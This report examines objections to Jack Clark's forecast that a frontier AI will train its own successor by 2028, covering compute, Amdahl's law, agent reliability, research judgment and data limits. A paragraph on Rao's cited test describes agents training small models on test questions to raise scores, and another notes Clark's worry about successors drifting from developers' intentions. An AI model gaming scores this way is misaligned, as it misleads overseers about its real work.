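# Bottleneck objections to Jack Clark's forecast that AI will build its own successor by 2028

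## Clark's forecast and what it means for a loop to have a bottleneck

Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), some writers apply the phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. AI already meets the first definition, since most programmers at the leading AI companies now write their code through AI systems, but full automation is still a forecast.

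On 4 May 2026, in issue 455 of his AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave odds of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) will be able to build its own successor in the strict sense, training it with no human involved. If pushed for a figure for 2027, he would say 30%. These numbers imply that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028 is about 43% (30 of the remaining 70 points). In this report, "Clark's milestone" means the ability he describes, and "the successor-building loop" means the cycle in which an AI system develops a better one, which then develops the next.

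Clark's wording varies slightly. His essay describes a system that could "plausibly" build its successor, and later a model that is able to train one. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he imagined telling a system to make a better version of itself and the system doing so on its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also takes him to mean a more powerful successor. The sensible reading is that the forecast concerns the ability to build a better successor, since a model that could only build a worse one would be of little interest. A company might have a model with this ability and never give it enough chips for a full-scale attempt.

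Clark bases the forecast on many test results, most of them public. The tests measure how well AI systems write software, how long a task they can finish without help, and how well they do parts of AI development, such as reproducing a published paper or tuning a small model. Clark grants that every test has flaws and bases his case on the combined trend. That trend is steep, with several scores rising from low to near the maximum in under three years. None of the tests has an AI system build a frontier model, so Clark is extrapolating from parts of the job to the whole.

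### Engineering, research and what Clark concedes

Clark divides the work of building AI systems into AI engineering and AI research. Engineering consists of coding, debugging, tuning and running experiments, and he thinks AI can already automate large parts of it, perhaps all. Research includes deciding what to try, and he says it is not yet clear how much of this work AI can take over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote in June 2026, makes nearly the same distinction.

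Clark is unsure about AI's ability to do research, but he still forecasts research without humans because he thinks AI mostly advances without brilliant ideas. Researchers take a system that works, scale up something such as the data or computing power, see what breaks, fix it and scale again. Years of what he calls "meat and potatoes" work separate inventions like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Much of the remaining research is running variations on old experiments, which an AI system can choose as well as run. So he thinks it a safe bet that even an uncreative AI could advance itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

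The weak point here is the word "fix", because someone has to decide which of twenty possible fixes deserves an expensive run. Clark admits that intuition helps in picking what to vary. Research judgment, which researchers also call "research taste", is the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth their cost. Clark's argument works if this skill is just more engineering, but if it isn't, engineering tests give little evidence of whether AI has it.

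Clark also concedes that frontier models are much more expensive than small ones and take many people working very hard to build, so he expects the first proof of concept, within a year or two of the essay, to involve a smaller model. He put the odds for 2027 so much lower because, he wrote, AI had not yet shown creativity in a "transformative and major way". His best evidence of such creativity in May was suggestive work in mathematics, such as a project that tried one of Google's Gemini models on around 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians found interesting. He also expects the wider economy to slow down wherever fast digital work has to wait for physical processes such as drug trials.

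The point about creativity has become outdated fastest. In *Import AI 476*, published on 12 October, Clark (2026) wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027, though he had earlier favoured 2028. He gave no new percentages. One of his reasons was the year's series of mathematical results that seemed creative. Such results have continued. In *Import AI 480*, Clark reported that a startup's system had proved a quantum computing conjecture, open since 2008, by its third day of work. That is far beyond the Erdős results. But a computer can check every step of a proof, and nobody has a comparable way to check a hunch about how to train a model. In May, Clark acknowledged that mathematics and computer science might be unusually open to machine invention.

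His other reason bears more directly on AI research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that coding skill would not affect the score. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing power for its experiments than the best human attempt to reach the same result, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. On this measure of how efficiently models reach an expert's standard, frontier models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. On Sherburn's separate measure of the quality of the final results, they have kept to the old pace, doubling every 14.6 months. The test also gave every model its research problem, a limit that NDTV's *AI Could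 Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) pointed out when it reported Clark's change of mind. Choosing the problem is the part of research he was least sure about in May.

Clark wrote that if the milestone has not come by the end of 2028, the miss will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in the current technical approach, and people will have to invent the way forward. Few forecasters commit in advance to what a miss would mean, and it is to his credit that he did. But the inference is too strong. The milestone could also slip because chips ran short, or because no company would risk a frontier training run on a system with nobody in charge, and neither would reveal much about the technology itself.

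### Four claims that travel together

Several critics, among them James Pethokoukis in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, accepted much of Clark's evidence and replied that something else would hold the loop back. A bottleneck, in this sense, is an input or step that limits the speed of the whole process however much the other inputs grow. Whether a given bottleneck counts against Clark depends on which of these claims it is aimed at:

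1. AI systems automate AI engineering.
2. A frontier model builds its successor without people, which is Clark's milestone.
3. The loop then speeds up, generation after generation.
4. The economy is transformed.

Clark's 60% applies only to the milestone, though he also believes versions of the other claims and argues for them elsewhere. He described an intelligence explosion to Axios as AI systems suddenly improving at blinding speed. In an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund, printed in full in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he predicted that science as a whole will speed up and change the course of the world economy. He quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 predicted that intelligent machines would create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales. Vinge's prediction describes the speeding-up loop, and a reader with it in mind will easily attach the 60%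 to that loop instead of the milestone.

Clark's milestone requires only one successful pass around the loop, while acceleration requires many, each faster than the last or yielding a bigger improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model to work alone takes 12 months to build its successor. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the passes last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and together they take less than two years no matter how many follow. If a step that nobody can shorten holds every pass at 12 months, progress continues at one generation a year. If improvements get harder to find and each pass takes a quarter longer than the last, the passes last about 12, 15, 19 and 23 months, and progress keeps slowing. Clark's forecast comes true in month 12 in all three cases, so a bottleneck can prevent acceleration without preventing the milestone.

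Economists use a stricter term, self-sustaining acceleration, for what the halving sequence describes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines it as acceleration in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The paper warns that some people wrongly treat full automation of AI research and development as sufficient for this. Full automation isn't strictly necessary under the definition either. A company with a fixed staff of researchers could in principle satisfy it while people still chose the experiments, because the definition rules out growth in human labour, not human labour itself. So an objection that AI lacks research judgment could rule out Clark's milestone but still allow some acceleration, the reverse of the case above.

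Economic transformation has its own bottlenecks, as Clark acknowledges. He told Axios that today's institutions have very narrow pipes for new drug candidates. Slow drug trials are a good reason to doubt that a self-improving AI would cure diseases as quickly as software can be developed, but they don't prevent a model from training another model.

### Three uses of compute

The commonest candidate for a bottleneck is compute, the field's word for computing power, and the word covers three different uses.

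Training compute is used to make the finished model. Clark reported that Reflection, an American startup, trained its Beam model on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and then on about 10,500 of them for four more. That is roughly 11 million chip-hours, and Beam trails the best Chinese models with downloadable weights. Experiment compute is used to test ideas before committing to such a run. Sherburn capped each attempt at 40 hours on one older Nvidia chip, less than 1/200,000 of Beam's total chip-hours. AI laboratories also run far bigger tests, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Inference compute is used to run trained models, including any AI agents doing the research.

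The distinction matters because automation increases the supply of researchers, and each AI researcher takes inference compute to run. A company could run a hundred thousand of them and still have only enough chips to test a handful of their ideas at full scale. It could move chips from experiments to agents, but those chips can't run experiments while they are running agents. Better judgment can reduce the compute that experiments need. Sherburn defines this judgment, or taste, so that a researcher who reaches the same result with half the experiment compute has twice as much of it. On that definition, better taste works like extra chips. But it does not shorten the final training run, which took eight weeks for Beam.

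### Amdahl's law

How much a fixed step of this kind costs the whole process is a matter of arithmetic. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked it out in the 1960s for computers with many processors. If a share p of the original working time goes on tasks that become s times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 95 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times faster, that work takes 9.5 days. The other 5 days don't change, so the project takes 14.5 days, which makes it 6.9 times faster rather than ten. Even if AI cut the 95 days to nothing, the other 5 would remain, and the project would be only 20 times faster. The table gives the result for other shares of work that AI speeds up.

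| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | That share runs 100 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The 95% row, read from left to right, shows the successor-building loop running into a bottleneck. Each generation is a better worker than its parent, but the benefit shrinks. The first tenfold gain makes the whole process 6.9 times faster, the next multiplies that speed by about 2.4, and any further gain, however large, adds less than a fifth. Only a smaller leftover would raise the limit on the speedup. Cutting the leftover from 5 days to 2.5 would raise that limit from 20 times to 40.

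Even a ceiling of 20 would allow a year of progress in 18 days. People who invoke Amdahl's law against Clark therefore need to estimate the leftover share, because the strength of their objection depends on whether that share is nearer 1% or 50%. The formula also assumes that the job stays the same and that the slow part stays slow. A laboratory might run its slow experiments in parallel, or choose them well enough to need fewer, and then the old share would no longer apply. New slow steps can also appear. Anthropic found that once AI wrote most of its code, the people reviewing the code could not keep up.

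The formula calculates speed, but Clark's milestone depends on who does the work. If people spend the last 5 days choosing the research direction, the milestone has not been reached, even if the project runs at nearly 20 times its old speed. It has been reached if those days are instead the time chips take to complete a training run that an AI system planned, launched and will evaluate.

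## What the critics of May 2026 accepted and what they disputed

Three days after Clark's essay appeared, James Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in the subtitle of *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* that the evidence for recursive self-improvement is real and "So are the bottlenecks." Most of the essay, published in his newsletter *Faster, Please!*, is available only to paying subscribers, and the free opening neither lists the bottlenecks nor names Clark. In that opening, Pethokoukis accepts that AI systems are already very capable coding assistants and that agents that run experiments and debug models with little supervision are starting to produce results for at least some businesses. He writes that the next step is for such systems to work on AI research, with each generation helping to build the next more quickly than the last.

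The "everything" in Pethokoukis's title covers more than Clark forecast. Pethokoukis defines the Singularity as economic growth so fast that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail, and a model could train its successor without such growth. He wrote on 7 May 2026, so the eighteen months in his title end in November 2027. Clark gave a model training its successor a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, so on his figures even that will probably not have happened by the date in the title. Anthropic claimed less than either man that week. Axios reported on 7 May that the company saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research and development.

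By the summer, Pethokoukis was mainly disputing the economics. On 15 July, in *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that the economic argument of AI 2040, the sequel to a widely read scenario about a race to superintelligence, "isn't great" even if one accepts the technological argument. A week later, in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (2026), he placed himself in what he calls the Acela Corridor Consensus, a group of economists in banks, government and think tanks who consider generative AI an important technology but see no strong evidence of a break in history. He also wrote that he keeps looking for evidence that this camp is too cautious, and that recent data suggested continuous improvement in AI.

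Someone could hold all of these views and still think Clark is right about the milestone. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also separates the two questions, treating slow deployment as more about how AI spreads through industry than about how models improve. Critics who dispute the milestone itself have to show that something is missing inside the AI laboratory.

### Doing the parts and running the whole

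Arun Rao made the fullest direct attempt to show this in his essay *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028? Likely Not*. He puts the chance at under 10%, though he thinks it possible by 2036 and earth-shattering even then. The gap between him and Clark is wider than it looks in percentages. Moving from Clark's 60% (odds of three to two in favour) to 10% (nine to one against) would take evidence more than 13 times as likely to turn up if the milestone isn't coming as if it is.

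Some of the gap may come from the two men forecasting different things. Clark's figure is for a model that can build one successor, while Rao's is for "recursive" self-improvement with no people involved at any stage, which sounds more like the whole loop running unattended. Rao also thinks that closing the loop requires "near-perfect levels of reliability", a condition Clark never sets.

Rao accepts that AI is automating AI engineering. He expects that by 2028 the leading companies will use agents to write much of their code, plan experiments, tune smaller models and run large batches of tests. By June 2026, agents were already writing much of Anthropic's code. But he objects that Clark moves too quickly from a system that can do many parts of the work to one that can run all of it. Somebody still has to choose the research directions and the mix of training data, share out scarce compute,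 find out why a training run across many machines has failed, build tests that researchers can trust, interpret ambiguous results and decide whether the finished model is safe to release. Rao thinks much of this depends on taste and on an organisation's unwritten knowledge. As evidence, he cites newer, harder tests on which models did badly in the spring.

Only some of these tasks matter for Clark's milestone. If an AI system plans and trains a better model and people then decide whether to release it, the system has still built its successor. The same is true if people allocate the compute, because a company could give an AI system a fixed budget just as it gives one to a human team. But a system that needs people to choose its data or interpret its results has not built its successor alone.

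Sherburn's October test, which came after Rao wrote, weakens his case about interpreting results, at least for small experiments. The best model in the test needed less compute than the best human attempt. But the test did not have models combine many separate improvements in one large model.

That task was already the main worry of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in March 2026, two months before Clark's essay, when he published *Lossy self-improvement* in his newsletter, Interconnects. One of his examples is autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments directly on chips to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lambert says agents can make good progress on a single number like this, but people do not always find a model with a lower loss more useful. A similar problem comes up in post-training, the later stage in which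 developers turn a raw text predictor into a product. He reckons that over 90% of the difficulty there lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which he sees as a very different skill from improving one score.

Lambert compares this promise to that of AutoML, a set of methods for finding good network designs and settings automatically. AutoML caused great excitement while he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. The comparison is weaker than the argument it supports, because AutoML methods mostly searched through options that people had laid out in advance, while an agent can read a strange result, identify a possible bug and write a different experiment. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough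 to replace top AI researchers soon.

Lambert's point about improving many measures at once is harder to answer, because most of the evidence for automation comes from tests with one score each. High scores on ten such tests in separate runs do not show that an agent could raise all ten scores in the same model. Clark would reply that human researchers also manage this mostly by trial and error. But Lambert thinks the hard part is choosing between fixes that damage one another, and Clark says little about that in his essay.

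### How reliable an agent has to be

Rao next objects to the way people measure long tasks. Clark relied on the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By Clark's account, time horizons rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Rao replies that succeeding half the time is barely passable for an assistant and not enough for the scientist in charge of a project.

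If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task and finishes 12-hour tasks half the time, it finishes tasks of about 53 minutes 95% of the time. To finish 12-hour tasks 95% of the time, it would need a time horizon of around 160 hours on METR's measure. Clark's figures grew roughly ninefold or tenfold a year between 2023 and 2025, and at that pace going from 12 hours to 160 takes a little over a year. By this rough estimate, the objection delays Clark's milestone but does not rule it out.

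The assumption of even risk favors Clark's forecast, though. An agent might do most of a project without trouble but fail every time at one part, such as noticing that a promising result is an accident. Its time horizon on other kinds of work could keep growing while it still failed at that part.

Rao adds that errors compound. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time. If its failures are independent and nobody catches them, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. At 99% per step the chance would be about 82%, so small differences in reliability have large effects over a long project.

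But an agent can check a step and try again, and one agent can check another's work. Clark's essay describes AI systems that already act as critics and editors of other systems, and programmers who have AI write the tests for their code. The table shows how much checking helps in the same 20-step chain if the check never rejects good work and every retry has an independent 95% chance of success.

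| Share of failed steps that the check catches | Success with one retry per step | Success with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% |
| 80% | 79% | 81% |
| 95% | 91% | 95% |
| All | 95% | 100% |

Extra retries hardly help, since even an unlimited number adds at most five points to what a single retry achieves. The share of failures that the check catches matters more, so the reply to Rao works only if AI systems are good at recognising bad research. Some failures are easy to recognise, such as a program that crashes or a training run that collapses. Rao is more concerned with failures that look like success, as when a model scores higher because its training data included the answers, or when an agent mistakes a failed experiment for a promising one. In one test he cites, agents trained small models on the test questions themselves. This raised the score,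 so a check based only on the score would have passed the work.

Rao admits that human researchers make these mistakes too, and that laboratories rely on layers of review to catch them. This weakens his case a little, because unreliable workers can evidently build frontier models if they are organised well, and the same could be true of unreliable agents. But a second researcher is useful partly because two people tend to have different blind spots, and Lambert points out that today's models are very similar to one another. A checker that is a copy of the agent it is checking may well accept the same wrong explanation. In the table's terms, a laboratory that expected its checkers to catch 95% of failures might be getting 50%.

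Clark's milestone also needs only one working successor, and an agent that succeeds 36% of the time would succeed at least once in three full attempts about 74% of the time. Retrying is some help when a failure shows up early, in a small experiment, but much less when it appears only after the final training run, which Rao notes can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

Clark also makes a compounding argument, about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He calculates that a technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% accurate after 500. He therefore accepts Rao's kind of arithmetic, but applies it to the danger that AI systems building their own successors will gradually move away from their developers' intentions over many generations. Rao applies it within a single generation,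 to the danger that this process never starts. Clark says little about that possibility, perhaps partly because he treats each test result as evidence about a trend, while completing a chain of steps depends on how the abilities behind those results work together.

### Who decides what counts as success

Rao thinks that even if agents became reliable, people would still have to define success, certify that systems are safe, decide which risks are acceptable and judge when a result deserves trust. He expects this supervision to shrink but not disappear, especially where AI research involves medicine, law or defence.

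This objection combines two claims. The first is that AI systems can't judge results well enough to build a successor alone, which would make Clark wrong. The second is that people won't, or shouldn't, let them. If a company had a model fully able to train its successor but required human approval at every stage, Clark's forecast would have come true, though outsiders would have trouble finding out. A reader raised this problem in a comment under Rao's essay, asking how anybody would ever tell if recursive self-improvement means that one Claude model could build a better one, since Anthropic is "obviously not going to try that out". The same reader said that on a looser definition, in which AI makes some parts of AI research ten times faster, it has probably happened already.

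The reader may be too sure about Anthropic, but the difficulty is real. Clark expects a trial with a small model first, and that would be cheap enough to run. But it would not show whether the same system could manage a frontier run, where more things go wrong and each mistake costs more.

Lambert doubts that a company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute and let them experiment on their own from start to finish. By comparison, the improvements that agents were making in March used less than $1 million of resources a day. AI companies spend enormous sums on research and have to decide which teams get the chips and which projects to back. He expects people to keep controlling these resources however good the models become, but he does not think this slows research much. His objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that anyone will let AI do research unsupervised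 than to doubt that progress will be fast.

The whole industry could also choose to slow down, which would be a larger version of the same obstacle. Pethokoukis (2026) considered this possibility in *FP! Week In Review #43* on 2 August, summarising an essay he had published four days earlier. He had long doubted that government would delay AI much, and he didn't expect profit-seeking companies to hold back on their own. But more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter urging Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier", and he thought that this, together with public anger about data centres and warnings from chief executives, might lead to a real slowdown. He also wondered whether forecasters had been expecting a slower pace all along, which might explain why forecasts of human-level AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Kalshi, a prediction market, kept moving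 later despite news of rapid progress.

Pethokoukis offered this only as a theory worth considering, and those forecasts could have moved for other reasons, such as forecasters sharing Rao's doubts about reliability. The forecasts also concern general abilities across many kinds of work, while Clark's milestone concerns one job. Either a deliberate slowdown or the gaps in ability that Rao describes could delay the milestone past Clark's date, so a delay alone would not show which critic was right.

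### Whether the next model would come any faster

One contributor to the online discussion of Clark's essay argued that even if an AI system does train its successor alone, this might change little. The contributor compared automated routine research to a build system, which is software that follows fixed instructions to turn a programmer's source code into a finished program and then runs tests on it. A build system saves a great deal of work, but running it again on the same source code produces the same program.

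On this view, an AI system that automated routine research would use the standard methods of the day to prepare the data, train a new model and test it. This would be quicker and more convenient than the present process, but the methods would not improve from one run to the next, and each run would still need all the usual compute and training time. The contributor also expected automated research to break when asked for something unusual, as build systems tend to, and to need a person to repair it. One benefit is that each new model would know what had happened since the last one, so the models could keep up with a changing world.

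Clark's milestone requires that people no longer have to make repairs, but it might arrive without any acceleration. A company that ran an unchanged recipe on more chips and more data would normally get a better model, so an AI system that carried out the whole process would have built a better successor. The models would then improve only as fast as the company could add chips. This is the clearest case of an objection that disputes what people expect to follow the milestone rather than Clark's 60% estimate.

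The comparison holds only if routine work leaves the recipe unchanged, but Clark's examples include routine work that changes it. One of Anthropic's tests has a model speed up the program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher would need 4 to 8 hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. An agent that does this has made the next training run cheaper, and a build system doesn't do this for its own next run. Fiftyfold gains are unlikely on a frontier company's own training code, because expert engineers have already found many of the savings there. Such gains can speed up one generation of models, or several, and then run out.

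The contributor argued that AI systems would need new ideas to keep the loop accelerating. AI companies already employ people who have good ideas, and those people have not set off a runaway loop, so AI systems that merely match them will not change the timing much. The systems have to get clearly better results than people do from the same amount of research compute. The contributor thought this could be only one or two ideas away, but saw nothing in Clark's evidence that indicated when it would happen.

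AI systems could speed up research even if their ideas were no better than people's on average, provided that they or their human colleagues had enough research judgment to pick out the better ones. Suppose a company's researchers propose 1,000 ideas a month, and it has the chips to test 100. If AI systems add another 10,000 ideas of the same average quality, the company gains nothing by picking at random. But it gains a good deal if it can tell the better ideas from the worse ones, since the best 100 out of 11,000 should beat the best 100 out of 1,000.

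Sherburn's test makes nearly the comparison the contributor wanted, so it now gives some of the dated evidence that was missing in May. But at the low end of the margin of error, the best model did only slightly better than the best human attempt. The test also did not require models to find new problems, which is where the ideas that change a field often start.

Lambert's essay mostly addresses this part of the argument. He thinks a runaway loop requires three conditions: models can keep improving themselves, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He believes self-improvement is real but that friction undermines all three conditions, and he calls the result "lossy self-improvement". He expects that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

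Lambert's best example of friction is one researcher using more and more agents. Three or four agents working on different parts of a problem help a lot. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40. Very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to meet the same limit soon. He argues that progress eventually depends on the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

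He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, which fits the limits set by a researcher's attention or the length of an experiment but does not cover agents that repeat one another's work. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of finding an improvement. Ten independent agents would find at least one about 40% of the time, and a hundred would do so more than 99% of the time. If the hundred take such similar approaches that they are equivalent to only ten independent agents, the chance is still about 40%, even though the company pays for all hundred.

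The limit on human attention doesn't apply to a loop without humans, because AI systems would set the tasks. Repetition could still slow such a loop. It matters least where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, because one correct proof is enough and failed attempts use only compute. In AI research, each failed idea may also use up an experiment. A laboratory could reduce repetition by giving its agents different starting points or by using several different models, but Lambert doesn't discuss how much that would help.

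He also draws on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The passage he quotes supports this with patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is thin evidence about AI, since patents vary hugely in value, and patent law and patenting habits have changed. The idea is reasonable, because a loop in which improvements get harder faster than researchers get better will slow down, but patent counts can't establish whether AI research is in that position.

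Sherburn's figures are evidence against Lambert's straight line, because frontier models have been doubling on both of the test's measures, and steady doubling at any pace is exponential. But the test measures models' research skill, while Lambert's prediction is about how fast AI as a whole improves. Research skill could keep doubling while the resulting models improved by the same amount each year, if each new improvement needed twice the skill of the last.

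Lambert accepts that engineering is becoming automated now and that basic model research will follow, with AI systems moving from writing low-level code to deciding on a model's design and running minor experiments. He expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. But he doesn't see an easy route from there to discoveries that would open up a new kind of AI, such as systems that keep learning after training. He therefore expects a few years of lossy self-improvement, which would take up most or all of the time Clark allows.

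### The critics side by side

The table sorts these objections by the claim each one challenges. Rao's entry includes his argument that chips, memory and power supplies would determine how fast the loop runs.

| Critic | What the critic accepts | Bottleneck named | Claim it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, March 2026 | AI is automating engineering, and basic model research will follow | Narrow targets, agents that repeat one another, human control of resources | Mainly the speeding-up loop; also the milestone, if top researchers remain necessary |
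| Pethokoukis, May 2026 | AI codes very well, and engineering agents are emerging | None in the free opening | Unclear; the opening is about the speeding-up loop and the economy |
| Rao | AI will write much of the code and plan and run many experiments by 2028 | Reliability, research judgment, human supervision | Clark's milestone |
| Rao, on hardware | The loop may still accelerate | Chips, memory, power and data centres | Mainly the speeding-up loop |
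| The build-system argument | AI may automate routine research by 2027 or 2028 | Ideas no better than human ones, and the supply of compute | The speeding-up loop |
| Pethokoukis, July 2026 | The technological argument, for the sake of discussion | A weak economic argument | Economic transformation |
| Pethokoukis, August 2026 | AI is progressing rapidly | A slowdown that industry and government choose | The date of the milestone, and the speeding-up loop |

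## The argument that the loop would lack real-world data

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, concedes more to Clark than Rao or Lambert does. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he assumes that AI systems will automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence, or AI that outdoes the best people at practically every kind of mental work. He does not expect a data centre full of AI geniuses, cut off from the rest of the economy, to cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or run a Fortune 500 company.

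Reed published the essay on 7 May 2026, the same day as Pethokoukis's, and he names Clark among those who expect automated AI research to change everything. Yet Reed and Clark could both be right. The successor-building loop might keep producing AIs that were better at AI research but hardly better at anything else. Economists allow for this possibility in models that separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI would then have reached Clark's milestone, perhaps with acceleration too, but most of the economy would have changed little.

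### Practice, records and simulation

Reed thinks AI models get good at whatever their developers let them practise, and he sees little sign of a single general intelligence that rises with each generation. That would explain why a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Developers now add skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Somebody first has to build an "environment", a simulated workplace with tasks and a way of scoring them. At Mechanize, a company that builds environments, one engineer spends about a week on each to patch a single failure in a frontier model. Reed doubts that anyone can reach superintelligence by spending a week on each failure.

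This evidence is about present models, and Reed admits he may be misreading it. Training models on enough tasks might begin to help them with tasks for which nobody has built an environment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that something similar happened when developers trained early language models such as GPT-2 on more and more text. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that Mechanize seems to agree with Amodei. He replies that companies have invested heavily in reinforcement learning for well over a year, and that if it generalised that well, they would have shown it by now.

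Reed also thinks AI companies have the wrong kind of data for models to practise most jobs. The internet holds a great deal of writing about tasks but few records of people doing them. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, he compares current training to teaching AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, from chess commentary instead of games of chess. A model trained on commentary learns to write what a commentator would plausibly write next, and it isn't penalised for advice that loses. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, building today's coding models would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is now in the position coding would be in without the internet.

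The chess example supports Reed's argument less than it seems to. AlphaZero did not learn from human games. Its programmers gave it the rules, and it mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It did not need records because the rules determine who has won. Missing records therefore matter most where nothing can determine the outcome as the rules do in chess, so Reed's case depends more on his claims about simulation than on those about records.

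A common reply to Reed is that today's models waste data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as much, which leaves a lot of room to improve "sample efficiency", or how much a learner gets out of each example. Reed doubts that the industry has improved it much so far, and thinks better data explains most of the past gains. But his main point is that a learner 1,000 times as efficient could do with 50 recordings what today's models do with 50,000, and could still do nothing without any recordings. This is true, but the lack of data would hold up progress only until somebody made the 50 recordings.

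Reed gives two reasons for doubting that a company could simulate the practice instead. One is Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A test score may track ability well until a training process favours whatever raises the score, including tricks that don't improve the ability. On one popular test, for instance, human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept. An AI doing research in a data centre could see that its new model ran a simulated restaurant better, but it would need real diners to find out whether the model could run a real one. Reed calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", in which scores soar without a similar rise in abilities outside the laboratory.

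Reed's other reason, which he considers more speculative, draws on the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is any good depends partly on choices that millions of people make only when they can actually buy it. This information does not exist before the launch, so even a perfect simulator could not supply it. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a strategy board game that lasts about 12 hours. He plans for weeks before each game, but his plans are worthless by about the fifth minute.

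Reed's point about markets proves less than he wants, because human founders lack the same information. They launch something, watch what happens and adjust. An AI system that learned from a launch faster than they do would not need to know the outcome beforehand. Reed anticipates this reply and answers that AI researchers would have to develop a method for learning on the job and compare it with alternatives. He does not see how they could tell a good method from a bad one without trying it on a varied set of real problems.

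If Reed is right, superhuman ability outside software will arrive slowly, as companies deploy models, persuade customers to share data, or build their own factories and fit the workers with cameras. He would welcome a slow arrival, and he tells readers to discount his reasoning for that reason. He still thinks that superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years. Reed left the argument essentially unchanged when he recorded a narration of the essay on 26 August.

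### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, gives the main reply in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He expects AI researchers to find a much more efficient learning method fairly quickly, since humans prove that one is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo needed to train its driverless cars. If the new method could learn law, Pokémon and drug discovery from digital material, it would probably work in physical jobs too, and a small sample of real tasks might be enough to check that.

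Davidson's fuller version, published by Forethought on 8 September 2026 as *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, depends on a distinction between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. The transformer was designed to process text and now also handles sound, images and robot control. Davidson therefore accepts much of what Reed says about the patchy skills of today's models, but thinks it is weak evidence of how well a new learning method would transfer to other domains.

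His examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero learned Go by playing many games against itself, which it could do because Go also has exact rules. Developers who applied the transformer to images still needed enormous numbers of them. Only the human example has both features, since people do pick up unfamiliar work from a few demonstrations. Davidson points out that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, not for string theory, and that an AI company could do better by measuring transfer and correcting for it. Reed also appeals to evolution, because it worked on a varied set of real problems, and this is compatible with Davidson's point. The savanna had weather, animals and other people, and nobody knows whether a large collection of digital tasks is varied enough to take its place.

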